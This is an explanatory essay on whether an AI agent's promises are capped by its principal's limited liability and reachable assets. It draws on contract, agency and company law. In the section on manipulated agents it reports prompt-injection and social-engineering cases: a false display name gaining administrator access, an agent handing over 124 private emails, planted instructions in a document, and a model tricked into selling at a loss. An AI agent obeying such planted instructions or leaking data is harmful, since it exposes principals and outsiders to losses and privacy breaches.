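# Are an AI Agent's Commitments Capped by Its Principal's Limited Liability?

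## What makes a promise credible, and what puts a cap on it?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as negotiating, buying or agreeing terms, without waiting for approval of each step. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for, and the counterparty is the outsider to whom it makes a promise. A developer builds the AI model and an operator runs the agent as a product or service, though one company can fill several of these roles. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) notes that the law does not generally recognise the agent as a legal person that must answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may remain liable. A counterparty therefore has to collect from one of them, and can collect no more than that person or firm has within a court's reach. It is an open question whether this limit on what principals can pay also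 limits what AI agents can credibly promise. The question matters in practice because a number of researchers expect AI systems to be better than humans at binding themselves.

Suppose a small company has total assets of $100,000. Its AI purchasing agent agrees to pay a supplier $900,000 on delivery for parts made to the company's own drawings. After the supplier buys materials and starts production, the market weakens, and the parts are now worth only $600,000 to the company. The supplier could resell them for only $400,000 because they don't fit other companies' machines very well. Should the supplier have relied on the agent's promise?

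A promise's credibility depends partly on attribution, the legal step that treats an AI system's act as the act of a person or firm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that an organisation may be unable to enforce a contract its agent purported to make, or may be liable for an act it did not authorise. It also reports that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts. Even if the contract binds the company, the supplier's valid claim is against a firm with only $100,000.

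### The right to be sued

A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to expect the promisor to keep it, even when the promisor would gain by breaking it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses a slightly looser definition, under which a commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. The difference matters here because a supplier who never looked at the company's accounts might well believe its promise without good reason.

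Being open to lawsuits can make a promise credible. *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published in 1960), notes that law textbooks list among the privileges of corporations both the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. The second is an odd privilege, since nobody wants a lawsuit, but Schelling explains that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A firm that creditors can take to court can borrow money, enter contracts and deal with people whom it might harm. Once a dispute arises, this exposure looks like a burden, but the firm could not have done the disputed business without it.

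Schelling argues that a binding promise is necessary whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat and the other party does not control the final move. Such promises are hard to make. In his extreme case, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear to keep quiet, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding, so the prisoner is not released. He also lists more ordinary failures, such as a contractor who has no assets to pay damages and lives in a country that does not imprison debtors. The right to be sued is worth only about as much as a successful suit can collect, so the parties in such a case may strike a worse bargain or none at all.

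*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses a numerical example to show how enforceable contracts make trade rational. A buyer and a seller each get 1 if they do not trade and 3 if both perform. If only one performs, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Without enforceable contracts, each party does better by cheating, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other performs and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats, so rational parties do not trade. With an enforceable contract, the victim sues and the court awards expectation damages, which are enough money to put the victim in the position performance would have. After litigation costs, both end up with 2. Performing now yields 3 and cheating yields 2, so the parties trade, in most cases without going to court.

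The figures are schematic, but they show why the cheat's wealth matters. The court can reduce the cheat's payoff from 5 to 2 only if the cheat has 3 to lose. If the court can find only 1, the cheat keeps 4, which is still more than the 3 from keeping the promise, so the trade collapses again.

### A test for breach

The same reasoning fits in one line. Breaking a promise does not pay when

g < q × min(L, W) + R

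Here g is the gain from breach, q is the chance that the counterparty enforces its claim, L is the damages owed, W is the promisor's reachable assets (those a counterparty with a valid claim could collect from), and R is the losses that breach brings outside court, such as lost customers. The cap is min(L, W), the smaller of damages and reachable assets.

The argument for a cap rests on a result about accidents. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled people who can cause more harm than they can pay for, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident with a liability of $100,000 exactly like one with a liability of $30,000, since he loses $30,000 either way. In Shavell's larger example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, since the company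 can never pay more than it has.

The supplier's damages are the $900,000 price less the $400,000 resale value, so L = $500,000. By walking away, the company avoids paying $900,000 for parts worth $600,000 to it, so g = $300,000. Suppose q = 0.8 and R = $20,000. If the buyer were a richer firm with W = $1 million, its expected loss from breach would be 0.8 × $500,000 + $20,000 = $420,000. That is more than the $300,000 it would gain, so it would keep its promise. The actual company has the same contract wording, court and AI agent, but its W is only $100,000. Its expected loss is 0.8 × $100,000 + $20,000 = $100,000, which is less than $300,000, so it breaks the promise.

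The break-even point is W = $350,000. Below it, tougher terms do not help, because a clause setting damages at $5 million would still leave the small company's expected loss at $100,000. Certain enforcement would not help either, since it would raise that loss only to $120,000. Above $500,000, further wealth does not increase the expected loss, because the damages are then smaller than the company's wealth.

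Shavell wrote about accidents, which mostly happen between strangers. Contracts differ in two ways, with opposite effects. First, a promisor can eliminate the claim by performing. Shavell found that where people can escape liability altogether by taking proper care, they begin to do so at asset levels somewhat below the harm they might cause. The same is true in the example, where the break-even point is $350,000 and damages are $500,000, so the cap begins to matter at a somewhat lower W than a simple comparison of W and L would suggest. Second, a contracting party can read the balance sheet first and refuse to deal. Much of the harm from thin assets then lies in bargains that nobody makes, which was Schelling's concern, and these are hard to see in any record of disputes. The small company loses from this too. In the example, breach gains the buyer $300,000 and costs the supplier $500,000,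 so the two were better off overall if the deal was kept, and a company that could have bound itself could have shared in that gain.

The other two terms are open to some doubt. Enforcement is expensive, so q can be low for small claims even against rich defendants. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the podcast host Daniel Filan said that pursuing the theft of his phone would have required a trip to Britain that cost more than the phone. When the promise comes from an AI agent, the counterparty must first find the principal. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls tying every action taken by an AI to some human principal "thin identification". If nobody can make that link, q is close to zero and the principal's wealth is irrelevant.

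A poor company can still have a good name to lose, so a large enough R could offer a way round the cap. Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future dealings worth more than the immediate gain. For the small company, though, R would have to rise from $20,000 to more than $220,000, which is possible with a customer of twenty years' standing but unlikely with a new one. Salib, who co-wrote *AI Rights for Human Safety*, similarly told Filan that commerce built on reputation alone tends to stay small, among people who deal with one another repeatedly, and that reputation in the wider economy builds on law.

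Schelling's other remedy is to split the bargain into smaller ones. With ten separate orders of $90,000, a company would gain $30,000 by breaching any one of them but owe $50,000 in damages. A company worth $100,000 would honour each order even with R at zero, because 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000, which exceeds the $30,000 gain. But the supplier then has a credible promise about only one of the ten orders, which is little use if it must pay for tooling for all ten at the start.

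### Deterrence, compensation and performance

So far the test has covered only whether the threat of a claim deters the promisor from walking away. Counterparties also want compensation if the promisor breaches anyway, and they usually want performance most of all, such as getting the parts they paid for on the agreed day. Deterrence, compensation and performance are easy to confuse, but reachable assets affect each differently.

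Compensating the supplier takes more wealth than deterring the buyer from breaking its promise. In the example, a buyer with $400,000 would keep the promise because its wealth is above the break-even point. If it broke the promise anyway, through bad judgment or a sudden loss elsewhere, the supplier could win its whole claim and still be $100,000 short. Against the small company, the supplier's expected recovery is $80,000 on a loss of $500,000, or 16 cents on the dollar. The supplier would have to raise its price to cover that shortfall or turn the order away.

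Deterrence is a particular problem with AI agents because the test assumes that whoever decides whether to breach also bears the loss. This is mostly true of a purchase, because the principal's managers usually control the bank account. But when the agent itself carries out the promise, it may fail through error or because a malicious email has redirected it, without anyone having weighed g against the loss. Ciliberto and colleagues add that even if the law assigned obligations to an AI agent, that alone would not give the agent a reason to care about breaking them. Deterrence then has to work indirectly, by giving the principal a reason to choose and supervise its agent well.

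Performance depends only partly on money. Someone with much to lose is more likely to perform, and someone with no funds may be unable to, but for some promises no sum is a good substitute. In the travel contract that Ciliberto and colleagues use as their running example, an agency's AI agent books hotels and obtains a visa for a family, and must send the family's passport only to the designated consulate. If the passport goes to a fraudster, damages will not bring it back, however rich the agency is. Their remedy is a program that blocks any action the agent cannot prove to be within the contract, and W hardly matters for a promise of that sort.

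### Where the law lowers the numbers

Poverty is one reason for a low cap. The law and contracts made under it create others, and each reason affects a different part of the test.

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. The company itself owes the full $500,000, but W generally does not include its shareholders' houses and savings.

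Discharge, the release of an individual from unpaid debts at the end of a bankruptcy, reduces W by putting most of the debtor's future earnings out of creditors' reach. A young surgeon with no savings and a long career ahead, for example, has large future earnings that a creditor could rely on if the law let the creditor claim them for life. Salib told Filan that people who owe more than they own are judgment-proof partly because the law lets them declare bankruptcy and walk away from their debts, and that this gives creditors a reason to work out how much they should lend.

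A contractual cap is a clause that limits L by limiting how much one party can owe the other. If the supplier had agreed to limit the buyer's liability to $50,000, even the firm with $1 million would have an expected loss of only $60,000 (0.8 × $50,000 + $20,000). It would break the promise and keep nearly all of its wealth.

### The human credibility deficit

There are good reasons for these rules, since people misjudge their futures. Salib conceded to Filan that some people regularly make the mistake of taking on debt that a later self must pay off, and said that how far the law should let people bind that later self is a perennial question in contract law. But the protection also makes people's promises less credible. A person cannot pledge a lifetime's income in a way that survives bankruptcy, or offer prison as security for an ordinary debt. Courts will not generally order someone to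 go on working for an employer, even if he firmly promised to. Schelling found it remarkable that neither persons nor nations have any simple, universal way to commit themselves. The resulting gap between what people would sometimes like to promise and what others can safely believe is the human credibility deficit.

AI systems might be better than people at making credible commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) sorted the devices that could help machines commit themselves into reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) considers the case where the AI itself is the device. A user picks an agent with built-in restrictions, and because the counterparty can observe which agent it is, cooperation becomes credible even though nobody knows what the user privately wants. People cannot make their own dispositions observable in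 the same way. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) identifies a possible harm from this gap, which is that agents may cooperate well with one another at the expense of humans who are less able to use such tools. Salib suggested to Filan that an AI that owed more than it owned could go on paying out of future earnings, since the law does not have to offer bankruptcy to every kind of entity. He was imagining AI systems with the right to own property, which they do not have today.

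*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that stronger commitment would make extortion and brinkmanship easier, and could leave no recourse when a high-stakes commitment turns out to be a mistake. An AI agent's commitment can also be less firm than it looks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* observes that a user whose agent has been altered to guarantee some action could still shut the agent down.

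A more basic difficulty for the supplier is that restrictions on an agent's conduct can stop it from cancelling the order but can't put $900,000 in the company's account. For payment, and for compensation when any other promise fails, the counterparty still depends on the assets of the agent's principal, which is either a person who can file for bankruptcy or a company whose owners aren't liable for its debts. Does the AI agent then inherit the limits of the people and firms it acts for?

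## Who is legally bound when an AI agent makes a promise?

A principal's limited liability can apply to an AI agent's promise only if the promise counts as the principal's own. In the running example, the supplier has a message from a purchasing program agreeing to pay $900,000 for parts. To collect anything, the supplier must persuade a court that the message came from the company, that it was an enforceable promise, and that the company has no good excuse for breaking it.

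### From a program to a person

Lawyers and programmers use the word "agent" differently. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law of agency, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on his behalf and under his control, and the other consents. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that software cannot consent, so no such relationship exists between an AI agent and its user. They regard AI agents as tools, which extend what their owners can do. A legal agent instead extends the principal's legal personality, so the agent can change what the principal owes.

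A company can be responsible for what a tool such as a chatbot tells its customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a static page or in a chat window.

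Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. In reply to a question about bereavement fares, the chatbot invited customers who had already travelled to apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. A page linked from that reply ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages (the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares), C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

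The decision establishes less about promises than its result suggests. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the victim lost money by reasonably relying on a careless and misleading statement. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. Air Canada raised a contractual defence based on its published tariff, but the defence failed because the airline did not produce the relevant part of the document. An airline that produced this evidence might do better. The decision also carries little weight as authority. Business Law Today conceded that it is "not a court decision", and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

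The credibility of an AI agent's promise depends a good deal on whether the victim's claim is for breach of contract or negligent misrepresentation. A buyer who breaks a contract generally owes damages however careful it was, but a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that a rare false statement was not negligent. The damages can also differ, because courts award expectation damages for breach of contract, whereas damages for misrepresentation aim to put the victim where it would have been if nobody had made the statement. In Moffatt's case this made little difference, because the tribunal measured the loss against the discounted fare.

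It would matter to the supplier. Suppose it spent $700,000 making the parts only because of the agent's message, then resold them for $400,000. It has lost $300,000, but its contract damages would be $500,000. If L falls to $300,000, even the richer buyer, with $1 million, has an expected loss from breach of 0.8 × $300,000 + $20,000 = $260,000, which is less than the $300,000 it gains by walking away. A court could therefore hold a wealthy company responsible for its agent's words and still leave it with a reason to break the promise.

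### Contracts that no human saw

A contract made entirely by programs can still bind people. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, involved a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine, where the trading firm B2C2 bought and sold using its own software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. This eventually led to 13 trades in which B2C2 sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate of around 0.04.

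The price of 10 bitcoin per ether came from Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2 who had written most of its software. The software needed a price to start from, so he gave it this fallback for when the exchange's list of orders was empty or nearly empty. Two customers trading with borrowed ether were on the other side of the trades. They paid about 3,093 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which would have cost about 12 bitcoin at the market price.

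Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it. The majority of the court held that nothing in the exchange's terms allowed Quoine to cancel on its own, and that no mistake by the two customers invalidated the trades. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2. The trades were binding even though no human had agreed to any of them individually.

The two customers' accounts did not hold enough bitcoin to cover the price, and their balances went negative. B2C2 sued the exchange for undoing the trades, so the court did not have to decide what B2C2 could have collected from the customers.

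### Obvious mistakes

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a party who was fundamentally mistaken about a contract's terms if the other side knew of the mistake and took advantage of it. A program does not know anything in the relevant sense, so the court had to choose a person whose knowledge would count, and it chose the programmer. As the law firm RPC explains in *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, the court reasoned that an algorithm works within parameters set by its programmer and will generally do only what he programmed it to do.

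*Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, a summary by the law firm WongPartnership, sets out the test. The mistaken party can escape the contract if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the program's offer, and acted to take advantage of that mistake. The relevant period runs from the programming until the contract is formed, whereas the lower court had looked only at when the program was written. Boonen's conduct did not meet these conditions. According to Asia Law Network, the court found that B2C2 had no actual knowledge of a mistake, and that the buyers' error was in any case an assumption about how the exchange worked, which the doctrine does not cover.

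This reasoning suits a program like B2C2's, which the judgment calls deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. An AI agent built on a language model is different. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* deals with unilateral mistake where the program's output isn't fixed in advance and no human supervises it. Suppose the supplier also uses an AI agent, which accepts a price that the buyer's agent has plainly got wrong. The engineers who trained the supplier's model have never heard of either company, and the supplier's sales manager may have told the agent only to fill the order book, so none of them has thought about this price. Because the court extended the relevant period up to the moment of contract, a manager who sees the odd price and lets the deal go through would probably have the necessary knowledge. If nobody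 looks, it is hard to say whose knowledge a court should examine.

The doctrine is easier to apply when a human acts for the supplier. If the buyer's agent had written $9 million instead of $900,000, and the supplier's manager had noticed and hurried to accept, the buyer would have a good case for release from the contract. Its case would be poor if the agent had overpaid by only 10%, since a seller has no reason to think a good price is a mistake.

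Many disputes of this kind never reach a judge. In 2026 a chatbot at BMW Toronto, a car dealership, made an offer of $27,162.79. The dealership revoked the offer, then honoured it after the press got in touch. Desai and Riedl mention the founder of an online business who also honoured prices his AI tools had quoted to customers in error. Neither outcome shows what the law required. In the test for breach, the dealership's R was probably larger once reporters were asking questions, and it may have lost less by paying than it would have from the publicity.

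### Missing authority and manipulated agents

A principal may also claim that the agent had no authority to make the promise. With human agents, actual authority covers the principal's instructions and whatever else the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. In Desai and Riedl's example, a manager tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant probably has authority to choose a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75, because the document is urgent and the manager gave no further instructions. The assistant probably wouldn't have authority to charter a plane.

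An agent who exceeds instructions can still bind the principal if the agent has apparent authority, which exists when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized to act. Desai and Riedl explain that outsiders need some such protection because nobody could rely on an agent if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones.

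How these rules apply to software is unsettled. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and it is unclear what that would mean for a purchasing program. If a court treats the program purely as a tool, the question of authority may not arise, since a company can hardly argue that its own website lacked permission to display a price. The company would then have fewer defenses than if it had sent a human buyer. A court that applied agency law by analogy would let the company argue that the $900,000 order exceeded its instructions. The two decided cases offer little guidance on this, because Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information about a policy and B2C2's software did what Boonen had programmed it to do.

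AI agents are also unusually easy to deceive. Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that a language model processes its user's instructions in the same way as everything else it reads, and cannot reliably check who wrote what. They cite experiments in which a false display name was enough to gain administrator access to an agent's system. In another case, an agent handed over 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other private data after a stranger described the request as urgent. Deception can also lead agents into bad bargains. Desai and Riedl report that when Anthropic, an AI developer, let its model run a small office shop, the model fell for tricks about stocking tungsten cubes and sold goods at a loss.

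A counterparty who manipulated the agent into making a promise should not expect a court to enforce it. Under the reasoning in *Quoine*, such a person knew of the error and acted to exploit it. The case is harder when someone else manipulated the agent. Suppose a fraudster planted an instruction in a document that the company's agent read, and the agent then placed an order with an unsuspecting supplier. One of two innocent firms must bear the loss. Arguably it should be the company, which chose the agent and could have restricted it. The company also holds the records of what the agent read, and if it regrets a bargain, it has an incentive to allege manipulation. Cheong and colleagues want developers to keep logs that let others reconstruct what happened. They also suggest shifting the burden of proof where the defendant controls the evidence.

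Such defences weaken promises even if they usually fail, because they lower q, the chance of enforcement. The buyer with $1 million keeps its promise only while q is above 56%. Suppose the supplier would have an 80% chance of enforcing its claim if nobody disputed attribution, but only a 65% chance of winning that dispute. Then q drops to 52% and the buyer's expected loss from breach drops to $280,000, less than the $300,000 it would gain. The buyer therefore breaks its promise, even though it could pay the damages twice over.

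### What a human agent adds

The supplier would usually be no safer if the company sent a human buyer instead of a program. Section 6.01 of the Restatement covers the ordinary case, in which an agent with authority tells the outsider whom he represents. The contract is then between the outsider and the principal, and the outsider must judge the principal's ability to pay. An employee who signs for a named company owes the supplier nothing, even if he has the money to pay.

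This changes if the agent conceals the principal. Under section 6.02, an agent who says he is acting for someone but does not say whom becomes a party to the contract alongside the principal. Desai and Riedl explain that an outsider who does not know the principal's identity cannot assess its ability to perform, so the law assumes the outsider is not relying on the principal alone. Section 6.03 covers an agent who appears to be acting for himself. The outsider has agreed to deal only with the agent, so the agent must perform as though the deal were his own. Both rules give agents a reason to disclose whom they represent, which they can do more easily than anyone else.

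A human who exceeds her authority can also become liable for the deal. Suppose the small company uses an independent purchasing broker who has $400,000 of her own. The table shows the most the supplier could collect on its $500,000 claim. It excludes any claim against an AI agent's developer or operator, whose terms of service are likely to disclaim liability.

| Situation | Human broker | AI agent |
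|---|---|---|
| Has authority and names the company | $100,000, from the company | $100,000, from the company |
| Has authority but does not name the company | $500,000, from the company and the broker | $100,000, if the supplier can find the company |
| Has no authority, and the company escapes | $400,000, from the broker | Nothing |

If a human broker lacked authority to bind the company, the broker is liable to the supplier instead. With an AI agent, no one else is liable, so the dispute over authority decides whether the supplier has anyone to sue.

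The broker's $400,000 does more for compensation than for deterrence. The company's own expected loss from breach remains $100,000. A principal must normally indemnify an agent for costs incurred within her authority, but the broker's claim for indemnity would be against the same $100,000. Her liability does change her own behaviour before the deal. If she might have to pay for the parts herself, she would want to see the company's accounts before ordering them and would have good reason to name the company. An AI agent can be designed to run the same checks, but it has no money at risk if it fails to run them.

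Human agents are also personally liable for their own wrongs. Cheong and colleagues note that under the Restatement, an agent who acts within his authority is still liable to outsiders for negligence, fraud or misrepresentation. If a human employee had carelessly given Moffatt the wrong information, then under those American rules Moffatt could in principle have sued the employee as well as the airline. Suing an employee over C$650.88 would hardly be worthwhile, but suing a broker who misstated a client's finances in a large deal could be.

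The gap is probably small for most business dealings today, since large orders normally carry the buyer's name and most employees could not pay a large corporate debt. It would widen if many AI agents traded anonymously, because a human agent's own assets matter most in anonymous trades and the counterparty may be unable to tie an AI agent to any principal. Sellers are already objecting to concealment. Desai and Riedl report that in March 2026 an American court temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser to shop on Amazon's site while hiding that an AI agent was doing the shopping.

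### Using agency law without a legal agent

Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law works by making loyalty serve the agent's own interests. Human agents behave well partly because they could otherwise lose their assets, future income, reputation or freedom. An AI agent has none of these to lose, and its behaviour depends on its training, its operator's hidden instructions and its user's requests. Like Ciliberto and colleagues, they conclude that making the AI agent itself liable would not change its behaviour.

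They also don't think liability passes easily to the companies involved. One firm trains the model, another may host it, a third builds the product, and a user gives the instructions. When something goes wrong, an outsider can rarely tell whose decision caused it. Employers are liable for what their employees do within the scope of their employment. But courts decide that scope by asking, for example, whether an employee was pursuing a personal purpose, and that question has no clear meaning for software.

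The second argument is more persuasive for accidents than for promises. The supplier needs to know for whom the agent placed the order, which the order itself will usually show. It does not need to know which training decision led to the message about the parts. Even Moffatt, whose claim depended on carelessness, won although Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Tracing causes would have been harder if Air Canada had tried to recover the money from whoever built the chatbot.

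The argument about self-interest is harder to answer, but some legal scholars still find agency law useful. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it together with the economic theory of delegation to identify what can go wrong. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, whether it may delegate to other agents, and who pays for any harm. People who delegate to human agents have faced the same questions for centuries. Kolt accepts that the traditional solutions, incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on AI agents, which make decisions that nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. He therefore calls for new legal and technical infrastructure, including ways to make agents' activities visible and to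 assign liability for them.

Desai and Riedl use agency law only by analogy, as a list of harms, and look for engineering that would prevent them. They criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting outsiders, which is a serious omission if the question is whether outsiders can rely on an agent's promise. They also worry that calling software a legal agent would encourage companies to seek limited liability for what it does, and they call Air Canada's argument "quite predictable". They want the companies behind AI agents to remain responsible, which conflicts with proposals to give the agents legal personhood.

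Their main substitute for a human agent's liability to outsiders is a check before the deal. In their example, Marla's AI agent finds her a record player for $399. The agent can buy it only by sending her card details and credentials to the seller's software, which checks with her bank that the credentials are valid and the funds sufficient. Human agents may conceal the principal's identity or exaggerate their authority, and only the fear of liability restrains them. A seller's software can reject an order that lacks the required information.

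This protects a seller of record players better than the right to sue a human shopper, although Marla can still dispute the charge with her card company. It is less useful to the supplier, who must make the parts months before the payment falls due. A check on the day of the order would show that the company has $100,000. That might save the supplier from a bad bargain, but it would not give the company any more money to pay with.

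## How much of the principal's wealth can the other side reach?

Limited liability stops the unpaid part of a claim against a company from passing to its owners, but the company still owes the full amount. The cap on an AI agent's promise is therefore the principal's own reachable assets. A listed company also has limited liability, yet it could easily pay the supplier's $500,000 claim.

The amount a counterparty can reach depends on the principal's legal form as well as its wealth. Principals choose that form, sometimes with their creditors in mind.

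### What backs a firm's promise

Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, argue that a firm can serve as a party to contracts only if someone has authority to commit it and there is a pool of assets from which the other side can collect if it defaults. They call this pool the firm's "bonding assets". A person who trades alone meets both conditions, because they can commit themselves and the law generally lets the other side pursue everything they own if they break a contract. An AI agent can do much of the committing, by agreeing prices and placing orders, but it adds no assets to the pool, so the principal has to supply them.

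Criminal penalties, shaming and refusals to deal can also give a firm's owners and managers a reason to keep its promises. Hansmann and Kraakman think these are poor substitutes for assets, particularly when a company has many owners who change constantly. A supplier can hardly shame shareholders who hold their shares for only a few weeks.

Company law separates a company's assets from its owners' assets, which Hansmann and Kraakman call asset partitioning. One half is limited liability. The other half gives the company's creditors first claim on the company's assets, ahead of the owners' personal creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman consider this half more important because they think firms could not feasibly create it by contract alone. *Organizational Law As Commitment Device* (Ricks 2016) describes asset partitioning as the dominant view of what this body of law is for.

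The priority rule can help the supplier. Suppose the small company's owner personally owes a bank $900,000 and owns nothing except her shares. If the bank and the supplier divided the company's $100,000 in proportion to their claims, the supplier would get about $36,000. Because the company's creditors come first, the supplier gets the whole $100,000. Incorporation therefore reduces what the supplier can reach if the owner is rich, but may increase it if she is deep in debt.

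### An agent in a company of its own

A business can also partition its assets internally. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a firm that owns both hotels and oil refineries. It could run them as two divisions of one company or as two subsidiaries under a parent. Either way, the same board would control the same total assets. But a hotel linen supplier can judge how a hotel business is doing and probably knows nothing about oil. If the hotels are a separate company, a bad year for oil will hardly affect the supplier's chance of being paid, so the supplier may offer better credit terms.

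The arrangement also tempts the parent to cheat. If the hotel company gets into trouble, the parent might move the company's remaining assets elsewhere in the group, out of its creditors' reach. Several legal doctrines discourage this, but Hansmann and Kraakman say they are "by no means perfectly effective".

A firm could use the same structure for an AI agent. Suppose a group worth $10 billion sets up a purchasing subsidiary with $20,000 and has an AI agent order parts in the subsidiary's name. The AI model, its instructions and its supervising staff could be the same as if the parent had placed the order, but the supplier's $500,000 claim is against a company with $20,000. In the breach test, the subsidiary's expected loss is 0.8 × $20,000 + $20,000 = $36,000, while breach still gains it $300,000. A group could also do this with human buyers, but it is easier with software because copies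 of one agent can work for many subsidiaries without anyone changing jobs.

Checking the subsidiary's accounts before the deal might not protect the supplier, because the promise depends on W when the supplier tries to collect, and the parent has some control over that. The subsidiary could hold $600,000 on the day of the order and pay $580,000 of it to the parent a month later. Fraudulent conveyance law lets creditors undo some such transfers, but the supplier would have to discover the payment and then litigate.

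Thinly funded companies can serve honest purposes. In project finance, a sponsor sets up a separate company to own a project, such as a toll road, and lenders lend to that company instead of to the sponsor. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that the lenders can then evaluate the road without considering the sponsor's other debts. The lenders know which assets they can reach and set their terms accordingly. But a supplier dealing with an AI agent might not notice which company in a group is buying, especially if the agent's messages carry the parent's logo.

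### Looking behind the company

Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, a remedy called piercing the corporate veil. *Walkovsky v Carlton* (Fuld, 1966), a decision of New York's highest court, shows that this remedy offers little help to someone whose only complaint is that the company is poor. A taxi owned by Seon Cab Corporation had run down and severely injured John Walkovszky. Seon was one of ten companies in which William Carlton allegedly held stock. Each company had two cabs, and the complaint implied that each cab carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. Walkovszky claimed that the ten companies shared finances, supplies, repairs, employees and a garage, and that Carlton and the other stockholders should pay.

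The court dismissed the claim against Carlton, though it let Walkovszky try again with a better complaint. Fuld wrote that the law allows people to incorporate a business specifically to escape personal liability. A court could not ignore the company merely because its assets and insurance would not cover the victim's losses. Otherwise, thousands of drivers who each owned one cab through a company and carried the same minimum insurance would have been personally liable. Fuld wrote that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it.

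Fuld used agency law to explain when owners do have to pay. Someone who uses a company for his own business instead of the company's is liable for its acts, just as a principal is liable for a human agent's. To hold Carlton liable on this basis, the plaintiff would have had to allege specifically that Carlton and his associates were doing business as individuals, for example by moving personal money in and out of the companies whenever it suited them.

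A victim may also be able to reach the larger business that the company is part of. Fuld described an earlier case, *Mangan*, in which a taxi belonged to one company but carried the name of another, Terminal, which inspected, repaired and dispatched it. Terminal had to pay, although it held no stock in the company that owned the taxi. A parent that configures an AI agent, supervises it and puts its own name on the agent's messages looks rather like Terminal. It helps the supplier less if only the sister companies are within reach. Ten purchasing subsidiaries with $20,000 each have $200,000 together, which makes the expected loss from breach $180,000, well below the $300,000 gain.

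Keating, who dissented, thought the owners had deliberately kept the cab companies poor to avoid paying for accidents that were bound to happen. He noted that the cabs were the companies' only assets and were apparently mortgaged, and that the owners continually drained the income. He would have held all the shareholders liable. He relied partly on *Minton v. Cavaney*, a California case about a girl who drowned in a public swimming pool. The company that ran the pool had never had substantial assets, and the court held one of its organisers personally liable. So the supplier's chances may depend on which state's law applies.

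Walkovszky amended his complaint, and in a later decision, also called *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, four appellate judges let it go forward. Rabin, the one dissenter, thought the new allegations were vague and did not cure the original defect. The 1966 ruling therefore still left Carlton at risk, but it meant Walkovszky needed evidence about how Carlton ran the companies, and an outsider rarely has much of that at the start of a lawsuit.

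The doctrine covers broken contracts as well as accidents, according to a jury instruction published by the New York Courts. A supplier may get less sympathy than an injured pedestrian, though, because it chose to deal with the company and could have asked to see the company's accounts first.

Take the subsidiary with $20,000 and the parent worth $10 billion, and let p be the chance that a court that upholds the supplier's claim also pierces the veil and makes the parent pay. The group's expected loss from breach is 0.8 × (p × $500,000 + (1 − p) × $20,000) + $20,000. The AI agent's promise is credible only if this loss exceeds the $300,000 gain, which requires p to be above about 69%. In New York, a parent that keeps separate accounts and follows corporate formalities would probably put its own risk far lower.

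### Individuals who keep some of their property

A person who trades in her own name has no limited liability. If her AI agent had ordered the parts, the supplier could pursue her savings and investments as well as the money in her business. But creditors cannot take exempt property, which often includes part of the value of a home, household goods and the tools of a trade. The list varies from place to place. Bankruptcy can then discharge much of what she still owes.

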